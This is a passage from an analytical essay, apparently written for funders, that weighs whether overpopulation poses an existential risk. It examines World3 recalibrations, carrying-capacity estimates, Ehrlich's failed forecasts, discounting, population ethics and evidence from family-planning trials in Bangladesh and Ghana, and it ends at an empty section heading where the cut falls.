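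| Scenario | Main assumption | Outcome | Times closest to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | past trends continue | collapse from depletion | 4 |
| Business as usual 2 | twice the resources | collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | twice the resources and very rapid technical progress | moderate decline | 7 |
| Stabilised world | the same technology, smaller families and limits on industry | no collapse | 3 |

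Herrington called her findings inconclusive on whether the world is heading for collapse. The two scenarios that fitted best barely differ before 2020, but one ends in collapse and the other in a fairly mild decline. The modellers had also adjusted World3 to match data up to 1990, so only the agreement over the roughly three decades after that tests the model.

A good fit before the turning point can reveal little about what follows. For example, two populations could start at 1, grow at first by a little under 3 per cent a year, and follow standard S-shaped curves that level off at 10 and 20. After thirty years they would stand at 2.15 and 2.29, a difference of 7 per cent. Herrington allowed differences of up to 20 per cent because global data are rough, so she could not have told these two apart. A third population could follow either curve for thirty years and crash in the thirty-first.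 Evidence favours a theory only if rival theories made that evidence less likely, so someone who gave collapse a one-in-five chance before reading about the fit should still do so afterwards.

Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, went further and used a computer to vary 35 of World3's parameters, one after another, until the output matched eight series of data as closely as possible. Most of the series covered fifty years. The overall error fell by 18 per cent, but the recalibrated model still produces a collapse, between 2024 and 2030, because of resource depletion.

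Some of the new parameter values are hard to believe. The delay before persistent pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to more than 100, and the average life of industrial capital rose from 2 years to 15. The share of working-age people in the labour force came out at 102 per cent, which is impossible. The error for human welfare was about twice that of the standard run. The impossible labour figure shows that values found by a search over 35 parameters can reproduce the curves but need not describe the real economy.

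Nebel and colleagues also point to signs that the turn has begun. The world death rate rose in 2020, and the UN's indices of human development and education fell at around the same time. The Covid-19 pandemic is an obvious explanation, and they concede that World3 cannot reproduce short shocks of that kind. They also write that the links between World3's variables hold only while the curves are rising, because a society in trouble would rearrange itself. If so, the model can give a reason to expect growth to stop, but it cannot predict how bad things would be afterwards. In an earlier recalibration, *Understanding Global Systems Today* (2015), Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues warned that the assumptions about resources and pollution, the two causes of the collapses, are hard to check against available data.

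Bardi (2025) is bolder in *Are we on the Edge of Collapse?*. He has always said that models are not predictions, but he gives World3's output more weight as the date approaches. A model doesn't become more accurate as its deadline nears, although it does become easier to test. If world industrial output per head falls for several years before 2030, without a war or pandemic to explain it, Nebel and colleagues will have evidence that Herrington did not. If it keeps rising, their version of World3 is wrong. World3's original builders gave a vaguer date in their 1992 sequel, *Beyond the Limits*, which called collapse the most likely result of unchanged policies "within another few decades". After 34 years, that forecast has missed, or at least has not yet been proved right.

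### Why estimates of carrying capacity disagree

Another way to test the claim is to estimate how many people the Earth can support and check whether the population already exceeds that number. Cohen cites a review of 94 such estimates from 51 studies. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, the lowest estimate, 650 million, assumes simple technology and treats water as the limit, while the highest, 288 billion, assumes that every country has the best technology of the future.

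The formula for Malthus's resting point helps to explain why the estimates vary so widely. With α at one-third, the number of people the land can support is proportional to the cube of A/s, technology divided by the standard of living. If one researcher assumes twice the technology and half the standard of living that another does, their estimates will differ by a factor of 64. The highest estimate is about 440 times the lowest, and a disagreement of less than eightfold over A/s would produce that gap. Most of the spread may therefore come from different assumptions about future technology and acceptable living standards, which measuring the Earth more carefully would not settle.

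Critics dispute environmentalist Ted Nordhaus's view that people can keep raising the planet's carrying capacity through engineering and social change. Undark's *Ted Nordhaus Is Wrong* objects that few ecologists would give up the concept of carrying capacity, which works so well for other species. Perhaps so, but people, unlike deer, can increase their food supply by breeding better crops.

Bradshaw and colleagues tried to avoid such assumptions by relying on population totals. Their "sustainable" figure of about 2.5 billion is meant to be the population at which growth was fastest between 1800 and 1949, the period they examined. By their own account, growth peaked in 1929–30, when the world had only about 2.1 billion people. They give no strong reason why the size at which a population grows fastest should also be the size the Earth can sustain. The figure also depends on their choice of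 period, which excludes a higher peak in growth in 1962–63, when there were a little over three billion people.

Bradshaw and colleagues support the figure of 2.5 billion with a calculation based on the ecological footprint, an estimate of how much productive land and sea people need to supply what they use and absorb their waste. Humanity currently uses the equivalent of 1.7 Earths, and they set a target of half an Earth to leave a margin for nature. Current use is therefore 3.4 times the target, and dividing a population of 8 billion by 3.4 gives 2.35 billion. A target of 0.7 Earths would give 3.3 billion, and a target of one Earth would give 4.7 billion. In their reply to Haubrock, they say the exact target doesn't matter because any value below one implies too many people. Any such target does imply a population smaller than today's, but the result is close to 2.5 billion only because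 they chose a half.

The paper's best argument is that 8 billion people are too many at present levels of consumption and with present technology, even if they could use everything the whole Earth regrows. People can live well beyond what nature regrows while they have stocks to run down, as the families on the island did, so today's rising life expectancy doesn't prove that today's numbers are sustainable. However, much of the footprint is the forest that would be needed to absorb carbon dioxide, and replacing coal with clean power would shrink that part without any change in population.

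Scarcity also poorly explains how population growth has slowed. Meadows and colleagues wrote that all the natural limits to population work by raising the death rate. But growth has slowed since the 1960s because birth rates fell, and Bradshaw and colleagues find that life expectancy rose throughout. Their paper suggests that parents might be having fewer children because they feel crowded. If so, one would expect growth to slow first where people are shortest of food and money, but it slowed last there. In sub-Saharan Africa it began to slow only around 2010, some fifty years later than in Europe, North America and East Asia.

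Haubrock also objected to the paper's evidence on the environment. Population statistically accounts for over 90 per cent of the variation in global temperature after 1962, but two things that both rise steadily will correlate closely even if neither affects the other. Bradshaw and colleagues accept this and describe the correlation as corroboration, not proof of cause. ScienceAlert advised its readers to treat the carrying-capacity figures as estimates that hold only within the data behind them.

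Flinders University's *Global human population pushing Earth past breaking point* (2026) acknowledges support from Population Matters, a charity that campaigns for a smaller population, and lists Paul Ehrlich as a co-author. Neither fact makes the calculations wrong. Ehrlich's earlier forecasts are easier to judge because the dates he gave have passed.

### Ehrlich's famines and the bet

In *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich predicted that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death". He added that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate.

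Ehrlich's forecast can be checked without an exact count of famine victims. About four billion people were alive in the mid-1970s. If 200 million of them had starved over ten years, that would have added 20 million deaths a year, or five per thousand people. The death rate was 12 per thousand in 1968, so it would have risen to about 17. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died*, a hostile obituary in a libertarian magazine, reports that it instead fell, reaching 8 per thousand by 2023. A death rate can fall because a population is young, but life expectancy, which doesn't depend on the population's age structure, also improved, from 57 years to 73. Food supply per person grew by more than a third after the 1960s. Famines did occur in the 1970s, but they were far smaller than Ehrlich had forecast.

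Ehrlich also lost a famous bet with Julian Simon about metal prices. In 1980 Ehrlich and some colleagues chose $1,000 worth of five metals (copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten), and Simon bet that they would be cheaper in ten years, after inflation. The loser would pay the difference. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07. The basket had lost 58 per cent of its real value while the world's population grew by more than 800 million.

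The bet was a fair test of Ehrlich's confidence, but a poor test of whether population growth brings collapse. The prices of the five metals tend to rise and fall together with the world economy, so the bet was closer to one test than to five independent ones. Ehrlich could easily have won a bet that began in a slump and ended in a boom, even with the same population growth. Metals are also the kind of resource for which Simon's argument works best, because they have owners and prices, people can recycle them, and manufacturers can often switch to other materials. A bet on fish stocks or the concentration of carbon dioxide would have tested his argument where it was weaker.

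### Were the warnings early, or did they help?

One defence from Ehrlich's supporters is that he was right about the danger but wrong about when it would arrive. In *Letters to the Editor, September 2026* (2026), published by the American campaign group Population Connection, a reader who heard him speak in 1996 writes that "technofixes" have only delayed the disaster and that other species are worse off than ever.

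The defence that disaster has only been postponed could be true. Farmers might be keeping harvests up by draining aquifers and wearing out soil, in which case today's output is already above the real limit. We could check this, because water tables would be falling across the main grain regions and each extra tonne of grain would need more fertiliser, energy or labour than the last. If growing food takes less of these inputs over time, the case for a postponed disaster gets weaker. Anyone who makes this defence also needs to name a date by which they would admit to being wrong, since otherwise they can count every good harvest as another postponement.

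The point about other species does not depend on collapse having been postponed, because wildlife can decline while people prosper. A funder who cares about wild animals for their own sake may think Ehrlich was right about something important, but a decline in wildlife is not evidence that civilisation is about to collapse.

The other defence is that the warnings helped to prevent what they predicted. This is hard to argue for Ehrlich's warnings, because he wrote that the famines would come "in spite of any crash programs". The timing also weakens the argument, since farmers in India and Pakistan were planting the high-yielding wheat of the Green Revolution before his book came out in 1968. Earlier warnings, from the 1940s and 1950s, may have helped to raise the money for breeding it.

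To establish that, a historian would have to show that funders paid for the research because of the warnings, and would not have paid for it anyway to make farmers richer or win allies in the Cold War. It would also help to compare governments that took the warnings seriously with similar ones that ignored them. If food supply improved as much in both groups, the warnings probably made little difference, and the forecast was a false alarm in the strict sense that the danger would not have arrived even if nobody had acted on it. If better wheat deserves the credit, the episode supports funding farm research rather than Ehrlich's main remedy, which was fewer births, "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail".

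### What fewer people would do for the climate

Climate change is now the most common reason for worrying about population, and population size clearly does affect it. Bradshaw and colleagues cite many studies that try to separate the effects of population, affluence and technology on emissions. These studies often find that 1 per cent more people means close to 1 per cent more carbon dioxide, other things being equal.

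We can therefore estimate how much a slower rise in population would help. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's forecast for 2060 is about 12 per cent below the US Census Bureau's, so emissions that year would be about 12 per cent lower if per-person emissions were the same under both. But warming depends on total emissions over time. If the gap between the forecasts widened steadily from nothing today, total emissions between now and 2060 would be only about 6 per cent lower.

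Even 6 per cent is a high estimate, because most of the additional people in the higher forecast would live in poor countries, where each person emits far less than the average. The gap between the forecasts also corresponds to a difference of about half a child per woman worldwide, which is much more than any charity could bring about.

Cutting emissions per person does far more over the same period. If they fell by 3 per cent a year, each person would emit about 64 per cent less by 2060. Having 12 per cent fewer people would then remove 12 per cent of the remaining 36 per cent, or about 4 per cent of what the larger population would have emitted without the cuts. Population matters less as energy becomes cleaner, and hardly at all once it is clean enough. Slower population growth would be a useful addition after 2060, when the difference in numbers is larger, but if the world is still emitting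 heavily by then, it will already be in serious trouble.

Local population growth can make the damage from a warmer climate much worse, even where it adds almost nothing to the warming. A city with twice as many people in the path of floods or drought has twice as many to protect as it adapts.

### Whether a collapse could be permanent

The case for treating overpopulation as an existential risk depends on whether the survivors of a collapse could recover. Falling numbers would ease the pressure, which is a reason to expect recovery, but Meadows and colleagues wrote that the survivors would have "very little left with which to build a new society" in any form that people can now imagine. If they were right, a collapse in which billions survived could still destroy most of humanity's potential.

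Rebuilding after a collapse might be harder because the easily mined ores and fuels would be gone. This is a real concern for fuels, since coal can be burned only once and an industrial society starting again might have to do without it. It is less of a concern for metals. Most of the copper that people have mined is still in wires, pipes and rubbish heaps, often in a purer form than in the ore. Survivors would also have books, seeds and a good deal of working machinery.

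World3 cannot settle the question, because its equations stop being reliable at the peak, according to Nebel and colleagues. There is no tested model of what comes afterwards. A funder who hopes to reduce the risk of human extinction by slowing population growth would therefore have to rely on a chain of events. Crowding would have to cause scarcity on a world scale, scarcity would have to cause a breakdown of trade and government, and the breakdown would have to lead to something like a nuclear war or leave the survivors permanently unable to rebuild. If, purely as an illustration, each step had a one-in-ten chance given the one before, the whole chain would have a one-in-a-thousand chance. Preventing nuclear war may be a better thing to fund, because it would reduce the danger whatever had caused the breakdown, while slower population growth would help only if crowding was the cause.

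## Deciding how much distant harm counts and whether fewer people would be better

A one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction amounts to 8.3 million expected deaths if only the people now alive count. The expected loss is far larger if everyone who might live later counts too. Campaigners against overpopulation often argue that these future generations would inherit the damage. But the usual way to prevent overpopulation is to have fewer children, so a funder also has to decide whether anything is lost when people who might have lived are never born.

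### The argument from a long future

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Nearly all the harm to people now alive is already done when 99 per cent die. Parfit nevertheless thought the step from 99 to 100 per cent was much worse, because it also prevents every later generation from existing. *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023) notes that his conclusion assumes humanity would have a good chance of recovering from the 99 per cent catastrophe. Without that chance, the difference in harm between the two catastrophes would be smaller.

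Parfit's successors have tried to estimate how much future humanity could lose. Recorded history covers about 5,000 years. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) say that humanity has over 200,000 years to go if it lasts only as long as a typical mammal species, and that the Earth could stay habitable for another billion years. They put the expected number of future lives at around 10²⁴, or about 125 trillion for each person alive today. On that estimate, even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction outweighs almost anything else a charity could do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for the same conclusion in a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*.

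The moral premise, as Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley put it in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, is that it doesn't matter when something happens. A child who dies of hunger in 2126 loses as much as one who dies this year. Most people accept this when they think about burying nuclear waste, and it is hard to see why a later date of birth should make a death less bad.

The case for spending more on preventing catastrophes doesn't depend on accepting the figure of 10²⁴. A measure that lowered the chance of extinction by one in 10,000 would save, on average, 830,000 people now alive, and governments already pay large sums to save far fewer. The long future adds most to the case for preventing permanent harms. Hunger in a crowded district is terrible for the people who go through it, but if their grandchildren eat well, the billion years afterwards are unaffected. Most of the harm that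 overpopulation could plausibly do is temporary in this way.

### Discounting money and discounting welfare

Economists usually give future costs and benefits less weight the further off they are. A discount rate of 3 per cent a year means dividing a harm by 1.03 for every year until it happens. At that rate, a harm of 1,000 units a century from now counts as 52 units today, compared with 370 at a rate of 1 per cent.

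| Years until a harm of 1,000 units | No discount | 1% a year | 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 608 | 228 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 370 | 52 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 137 | 2.7 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.0004 |

If the units are deaths, the 3 per cent column is hard to defend. It makes one death today as bad as 2.6 million deaths in 500 years. But there is a good reason to discount money, which is that people in the future may be richer, and an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. Economists combine the two considerations in a formula:

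discount rate = δ + ηg

Here δ (delta) is the discount rate on welfare itself, g is the growth rate of income per head, and η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1.5 and income grows by 2 per cent a year, the discount rate on money is 3 per cent even when δ is zero. A funder can therefore discount money at 3 per cent and still count a future death in full. Alexandrie and Eden separate the two rates in this way before they compare charities.

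The growth discount is only as accurate as the growth forecast, and anyone who applies a standard 3 per cent rate to the damage from a collapse has assumed that the collapse won't happen. If overpopulation did cause a collapse, and income fell by 1 per cent a year for a century, the discount rate would be minus 1.5 per cent. A loss of $1,000 at the end of the century would then count as about $4,500 today, because the people who suffered it would be so poor.

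The most serious reason for discounting welfare itself is that counting everyone equally asks too much of us. A tiny benefit to every generation for a million years could justify living in poverty now. This is a reason to limit how much people must sacrifice, but it doesn't show that later lives matter less. Defenders of longtermism similarly separate a claim about which actions have the best results from a claim about what we should do, as Thornley explains in *Summary*. Someone could accept the claim about results and still think that we may keep a good deal for ourselves.

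A small discount can also account for the chance that nobody will be alive to suffer the harm. If the risk of extinction were 0.1 per cent a year, 1,000 units of harm a century from now would count as about 905.

Much of the feared harm from overpopulation would arrive within a hundred years. Over that period, discounting at 1 per cent a year instead of not at all reduces the weight given to a harm by a factor of 2.7. People disagree by far more than that about how likely a collapse is, so the choice between these discount rates matters less than the estimate of that likelihood.

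### Effects that fade and dangers that continue

The philosopher Christian Tarsney finds the arguments for longtermism compelling at first sight, but he has examined an "epistemic challenge" to it, which is that we may not be able to predict the distant effects of our actions. A charity that persuades one generation to have smaller families doesn't control how many children the next generation wants. War, migration or a new religion could erase or reverse the effect.

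If a measure does the same amount of good every year, but each year there is a 1 per cent chance that some event cancels it for ever, it does on average a hundred years' worth of good, even if humanity lasts a billion years. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, it does a thousand years' worth.

Longtermists can reply that we don't know the rate at which effects fade. Even a 1% chance that the rate is as low as one in a million a year adds 10,000 years to the average time an effect lasts. The arithmetic is correct, but the value of the measure then depends almost entirely on a guess that nobody could check. Longtermists have a better reply in the case of extinction. No later event can reverse it, so preventing it is one of the few things we can do whose effects don't have to survive a thousand years of other people's decisions.

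Humanity still has to survive other dangers, though. David Thorstad, another philosopher, examined this problem in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022). If the risk of extinction is 20 per cent in every century, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries on average. Removing all of this century's risk raises that to five. If the risk is 1 per cent in every century, the expected future is 99 centuries, and removing this century's risk raises it to 100. Either way, the gain is one century, which is worth a great deal but far less than 10²⁴ lives.

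People who think the future is very dangerous should therefore, other things being equal, put less value on a small reduction in risk. Taking one percentage point off this century's risk adds a hundred years to the expected future if the risk is 1 per cent in every century, but only five years if it is 20 per cent.

The way out is to argue that the present is unusually dangerous, a "time of perils". If the risk were 20 per cent this century and one in 10,000 in each century after it, removing this century's risk would lengthen the expected future from 8,000 centuries to 10,000. Risk might fall that far if, for instance, people learned to control the dangerous technologies they are now inventing. But this claim needs its own evidence, and overpopulation provides none, because one generation having smaller families would not make a crowded planet permanently safe.

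### Seven billion people or ten

Suppose the world could have either 7 billion people with a well-being of 10 each, or 10 billion with a well-being of 8 each, where zero stands for a life that is no better than nothing for the person living it. Philosophers have proposed several methods for comparing such populations, and these methods lead to different conclusions.

| View | 7 billion people at 10 | 10 billion people at 8 | Better population |
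|---|---|---|---|
| Total: add up everyone's well-being | 70 | 80 | 10 billion |
| Average: well-being per person | 10 | 8 | 7 billion |
| Critical level of 4: count only well-being above 4 | 42 | 40 | 7 billion |

(The first and third rows are in billions of units.)

On the total view, a population of 10 billion is better than one of 7 billion unless crowding lowers each person's well-being by more than 30 per cent. The formula for income per head with fixed land implies that this increase in population lowers income by about 11 per cent if technology stands still and α is one-third. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, someone with ten times the income at which life becomes worth living loses 5 per cent of their well-being, while someone with only 1.4 times that income loses 35 per cent. On these assumptions, a follower of the total view should prefer the smaller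 population only if most lives are barely worth living, or if there is a great deal of damage that the income formula leaves out.

Parfit objected that the total view leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion. The 7 billion people with a wellbeing of 10 have a total of 70 billion, while a thousand times as many people with lives a hundredth as good have a total of 700 billion. On the total view, then, 7 trillion lives that are hardly worth living are better. Many philosophers reject the view for this reason. Ord (2014), in *Overpopulation or Underpopulation?*, replies that our intuitions are unreliable here, since most of us picture a trillion people in much the same way as a million.

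In practice, nobody has to choose between those two worlds. Greaves shows in *Optimum population size* that, on realistic assumptions, the total view implies that population growth should stop well before lives become barely worth living, because each extra person eventually reduces other people's wellbeing by more than their own life adds. Living standards at that point may still be uncomfortably low. In her simplest case, where people share a fixed stock of goods, the best population leaves each person with roughly 1.6 to 2.25 times the consumption at which life becomes worth living, for values of η between 1.5 and 4. In reality people also produce goods, so this case overstates how much an extra person reduces what others have.

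The average view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but has worse problems. Ord repeats an example of Parfit's in which nearly everyone is in agony and their children would suffer slightly less. Having the children would raise the average, so under the average view people should have them. The view also implies that a couple on a remote island should check how happy the rest of the world is, and how happy the dead were, before having a baby. Ord knows of no philosopher who still defends the average view.

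On critical-level views, adding a person is good only if their life is better than some positive threshold. In the example, the smaller population is better on any threshold above 3.3. These views avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, but they can imply that it is better to add a few miserable people than a larger number whose lives are good but fall below the threshold.

Person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. They would clearly favour a population of 7 billion over one of 10 billion if the same 7 billion people existed in both worlds, because each of them would be worse off with 3 billion others around, and those others would lose nothing by never existing. But a policy that changes how many children people have also changes when they have them and with whom, so by 2150 the two worlds would have hardly anyone in common. These views therefore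 give very little guidance on choices about the distant future beyond the interests of people already alive. Ord thinks all the main versions face "devastating" objections.

Anyone who claims that the world is overpopulated presupposes some answer to these questions. Greaves assumes that average well-being first rises with population, as people gain from specialisation, and later falls as they run short of land and resources. The best population size is at the top of that curve on the average view, and larger on the total view. If those sizes were 4 billion and 12 billion, today's world would be overpopulated on the average view and underpopulated on the total view, and measuring soil or water could not settle which view is right. Greaves observes that many familiar arguments for reducing the population rest on the average view, which nearly all the early economists who wrote about optimum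 population size also assumed. The choice between the two views also affects climate policy, as Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues found in *Impact of population growth and population ethics on climate change mitigation policy*.

The total view can still support a smaller population now. Suppose 10 billion people could live well for a century but would damage the land so badly that it supported only 5 billion for the next nine centuries. That would give 5.5 trillion years of life over the whole period, compared with 7 trillion for a steady population of 7 billion. Greaves takes seriously both this argument and the argument that growth will otherwise end in famine, but she finds them inconclusive. Population growth is slowing anyway, and Boserup may have been right that crowding leads people to better methods.

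Ord asks people who speak casually of a billion fewer humans to think of everyone who has ever lived in Britain and Ireland. They number fewer than a billion, and most of us would feel that something was lost if those islands had always been empty. This makes it hard to treat a reduction on that scale as involving no loss, though it doesn't prove the total view.

Funders need to be consistent about whether they count people who don't yet exist. Someone who wants to prevent a collapse because it would stop countless future generations from existing can't ignore those people when the remedy is for fewer of them to exist. Someone with a person-affecting view can welcome a smaller population, but has to give up most of the case for preventing collapse that rests on the long future.

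### People as a source of ideas

Ord's other reason for caution resembles Simon's. A larger population has more people who might write a song or invent a vaccine, and more people to benefit from each song or vaccine.

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, worked out what happens if new ideas are the main source of growth and the population shrinks. In his simplest model, the growth rate of productivity is proportional to the number of people. A constant population therefore produces steady growth for ever. If the population falls by a constant percentage each year, so does the growth rate, and the growth still to come adds up to a finite amount:

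highest possible productivity = today's productivity × e^(g/n)

Here g is today's annual productivity growth rate, n is the annual rate at which the population falls, and e is about 2.718. If g is 2 per cent and n is 1 per cent, the exponent is 2 and the ceiling is about 7.4 times today's level.

| Years from now | Population | Productivity growth | Productivity (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3 billion | 2.0% | 1.0 |
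| 50 | 5.0 billion | 1.2% | 2.2 |
| 100 | 3.1 billion | 0.7% | 3.5 |
| 200 | 1.1 billion | 0.3% | 5.6 |
| 300 | 0.4 billion | 0.1% | 6.7 |

With a constant population, productivity would reach 7.4 times today's level in a century and keep rising. Jones calls the other outcome the Empty Planet, in which living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes.

The ceiling on income is much lower if ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. With initial growth of 1 per cent and population decline of 1 per cent, Jones's simple model gives a ceiling of 2.7 times today's income. When he uses earlier research to estimate how much harder ideas become to find, the ceiling drops to between 1.6 and 1.9 times today's income. With initial growth of 2 per cent instead, his formula gives about 1.9 to 2.5 times.

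Even these ceilings are above where we are now. Nobody in the model gets poorer, and many people would gladly accept a world that was seven times as productive and had plenty of room. The loss is in what never happens: the medicines nobody discovers, and the people who are never born. (If knowledge itself decays, because too few people are left to maintain it, Jones finds that living standards do eventually fall.)

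The model is also a weaker argument against a small population than against a shrinking one. If the population fell to 4 billion and stayed there, productivity in the simple model would keep growing, at about half its present rate. Jones himself says that a constant population always produces new ideas, although progress slows if ideas get harder to find.

In a fuller version of Jones's model, people choose how many children to have and have too few, because parents don't consider the ideas their children might contribute to everyone else. If society starts subsidising births early enough, population and income can both grow indefinitely. Jones was surprised to find that if it waits too long, even the best available policy leads to the Empty Planet, because people already know so much relative to their numbers that another inventor adds little. In his calibration, it is too late once productivity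 growth has fallen below 0.1 per cent a year, which takes about 300 years in the table above. If ideas get harder to find, it could take closer to 130 years, which is still long enough to see whether fertility recovers by itself.

I doubt that population size is the best measure of the supply of ideas this century, because most people never get the chance to do research. Doubling the share who do would offset about 70 years of population decline at 1 per cent a year. Jones also says that automation and artificial intelligence could keep ideas coming with fewer people, and that the paper is not a forecast.

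### Whether to welcome depopulation

The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears examine long-term population decline in their chapter *With a Whimper*. If fertility stays below replacement worldwide, the population will keep shrinking rather than settle at a comfortable lower level. Suppose it peaks at 10.3 billion and fertility then averages 1.5, against a replacement rate of 2.1. Each generation is 71 per cent as large as the one before. After three generations there are fewer than 4 billion people, after five fewer than 2 billion, and after ten about 360 million.

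Most people who welcome population decline on ecological grounds want it to stop at some point. Keegan, for example, proposes 4 billion by 2200. They have a reasonable case for a smaller stable population. It would need less farmland, leaving more land for wild species, and Cafaro thinks other species have a claim to that land whatever people could do with it. Someone who agrees with him may accept fewer human lives and slower progress in exchange.

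Relying on depopulation to deliver this has two problems. First, it would come late. The UN's main projection has the decline starting in the 2080s, and species that die out by then won't return when farmland is abandoned. Most of the climate damage will also depend on how much each person emits before the decline begins. Second, the population would level off at 4 billion only if fertility returned to replacement at the right time. Advocates of a smaller population need a reason to expect that, and critics of decline need a reason to expect otherwise.

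Neither side has strong evidence about fertility two centuries from now, but some errors are easier to correct than others. If the world has too few people in 2150, there will still be billions of them, with time to respond. Changing course later can't restore a lost species or a collapsed aquifer. For the next hundred years, protecting habitat directly is therefore a better use of money than trying to raise or lower the birth rate.

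### Population programmes compared with preventing extinction

Alexandrie and Eden ask whether a change in population could last long enough to matter as much as extinction. They assume that governments already spend sensibly on protecting people now alive. A small donor who cares about all generations should then look for disasters whose long-term damage is unusually large relative to their immediate damage. They measure this by dividing the percentage of the long-run population lost by the percentage of the present population lost. For extinction, the ratio is 100 divided by 100, or one.

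If half the population died suddenly, and everyone's farms and factories survived, the ratio would depend on why people have children:

| Account of fertility | What follows the loss of half the population | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Social norms set family size | The population stays at half its former path | 1 |
| Malthus: richer people have more children | Survivors have more land each, and numbers recover | close to 0 |
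| Barro and Becker: higher wages make time for children more costly | The population falls further | above 1 |

In the third account, by the economists Robert Barro and Gary Becker, survivors are richer and can afford more children, but they also give up more income by staying at home with them. With standard values for the model, Alexandrie and Eden find that the population partly recovers from losses of less than 13 per cent, while larger losses grow over time. Only the Malthusian account fully supports Parfit's assumption of recovery, but it fits modern fertility badly.

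A war that destroyed half the people and half the capital would leave each survivor about as rich as before. Standard economic models would then predict no change in family size and no population recovery, so on this measure preventing such a war would be as valuable as preventing extinction. A pandemic that killed as many people but left the capital intact could turn out better or worse than the war in the long run.

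They then estimate the cost of making the population permanently larger. Saving a life with antimalarial bed nets costs about $5,000. The person saved also needs an average share of the world's capital, about $40,000, or income per head falls slightly and fertility changes. At $45,000 per person, $100 adds 0.0022 of a person to a world of 8 billion. If that proportional increase lasts forever, and 10²⁴ people are still to come, the $100 adds 275 billion lives. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $100 would save 300,000 lives if spent on detecting asteroids and 200 million if spent on preventing engineered or natural pandemics.

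Alexandrie and Eden warn readers not to take the 275 billion literally, and the result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the increase lasts for ever. If there is a 0.1 per cent chance each year that something cancels the increase, it lasts a thousand years on average, and 0.0022 of a person over that time comes to 2.2 years of life. That is a decent return on $100, but no better than ordinary charity. Preventing extinction doesn't lose value in the same way, although Thorstad's problem still applies if other dangers remain high.

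If population changes never fade, the same calculation implies that a family-planning programme that prevented a single birth would, on the total view, cause a loss of about 125 trillion future lives. Hardly anyone believes that preventing one birth does so much harm, including people who support the total view. The sensible response is to doubt that one birth changes the population for ever, and to judge contraception mainly by what it does for the women who want it and the children they already have.

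## Finding measures that work, and the harm done by coercion

Contraception may be worth paying for because women want it, but a funder who hopes it will slow population growth also needs to know how many births it prevents. In trials in poor rural areas since the 1970s, the reduction in births has ranged from about 15 per cent to almost none. The other approach is to raise what the land can produce. In the formula for income per head, A(X/N)^α, contraception and schooling slow the growth of population, N, while farm research raises productivity, A.

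### Contraception brought to the door

The best-known test took place in Matlab, a poor and flood-prone district of Bangladesh where a research station had been recording births and deaths since 1966. In the first attempt there, from 1975, elderly and illiterate village midwives handed out pills and condoms. The share of couples using contraception rose from 1 per cent to 18 per cent within three months, but after a year it had fallen back to its starting level. The midwives had no training in side effects and could not suggest another method to women who disliked the pill.

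A more intensive programme began in October 1977 in 70 villages, with 79 others as a comparison. Educated married women from influential local families, who used contraception themselves, visited every married woman about once a fortnight. They offered advice and a choice of methods, including injections. Women in the comparison villages generally had to go to a government clinic for contraceptives. Joshi and Schultz (2007), in *Family Planning as an Investment in Development*, found that by 1982 fertility was about 15 per cent lower in the programme villages than in the comparison villages, and that the gap lasted until at least 1996.

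The villages that received visits were not chosen at random. They lay in adjoining blocks, and by one early report their fertility was already 8 per cent lower than in villages without visits just before the programme began. It was 25 per cent lower just after, so the programme's own effect was nearer 18 per cent. Joshi and Schultz accounted for this earlier difference by measuring how the number of young children per woman had changed in each village since the 1974 census. Their measure counts living children, so it also allows for the children whose lives the programme saved.

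The programme saved many children's lives. According to the figures in *Comprehensive review of the evidence*, around 1985 about 150 of every 1,000 children in the programme area died before the age of five, compared with about 200 in the comparison area. Much of this difference was probably due to vaccination and other child health services, which the programme added from 1982.

The benefits to the women are less certain. Joshi and Schultz found that in 1996 women from the programme area had better health, higher earnings and more household assets. *Thirty-five years later* (Barham, Champion and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,820 women to 2012 and found that those from the programme area had borne 0.5 to 0.7 fewer children but were no better off, and were in slightly worse health. Weight seems to be part of the reason. In 1996 the programme had left fewer women underweight, but as diets changed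 across Bangladesh it left more of them overweight. The comparison villages had received the same services by 1989, so these figures show the effect of getting them twelve years earlier, not the effect of having contraception at all.

In the 1990s, a project in Navrongo, in the poorest region of Ghana, tested a similar approach. It divided the district into four areas. One had trained nurses living in the villages, another had male volunteers who worked through chiefs and elders to win over the men, a third had both, and the fourth had neither. Debpuur, Phillips and colleagues (2002) report in *The impact of the Navrongo Project on contraceptive knowledge and use* that fertility fell by about one birth per woman, or 15 per cent, over three years where nurses and volunteers worked together. They also saw some effect in both the nurses-only and volunteers-only areas, but Awoonor-Williams, Sory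 and colleagues (2013) say in *Lessons learned from scaling up a community-based health program* that neither nurses alone nor volunteers alone made a difference to fertility.

When Ghana expanded the programme, it neglected the work with men. Phillips, Jackson and colleagues (2012), in *The long-term fertility impact of the navrongo project in northern Ghana*, found that the expanded version had a negligible long-term effect on fertility. They think the early fall came from women leaving longer gaps between births rather than a lasting shift to smaller families. Even so, child mortality halved within three years in the villages where the nurses lived, and had fallen by 68 per cent by 2003, according to *The Ghana essential health interventions program*.

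### Free contraception at the clinic

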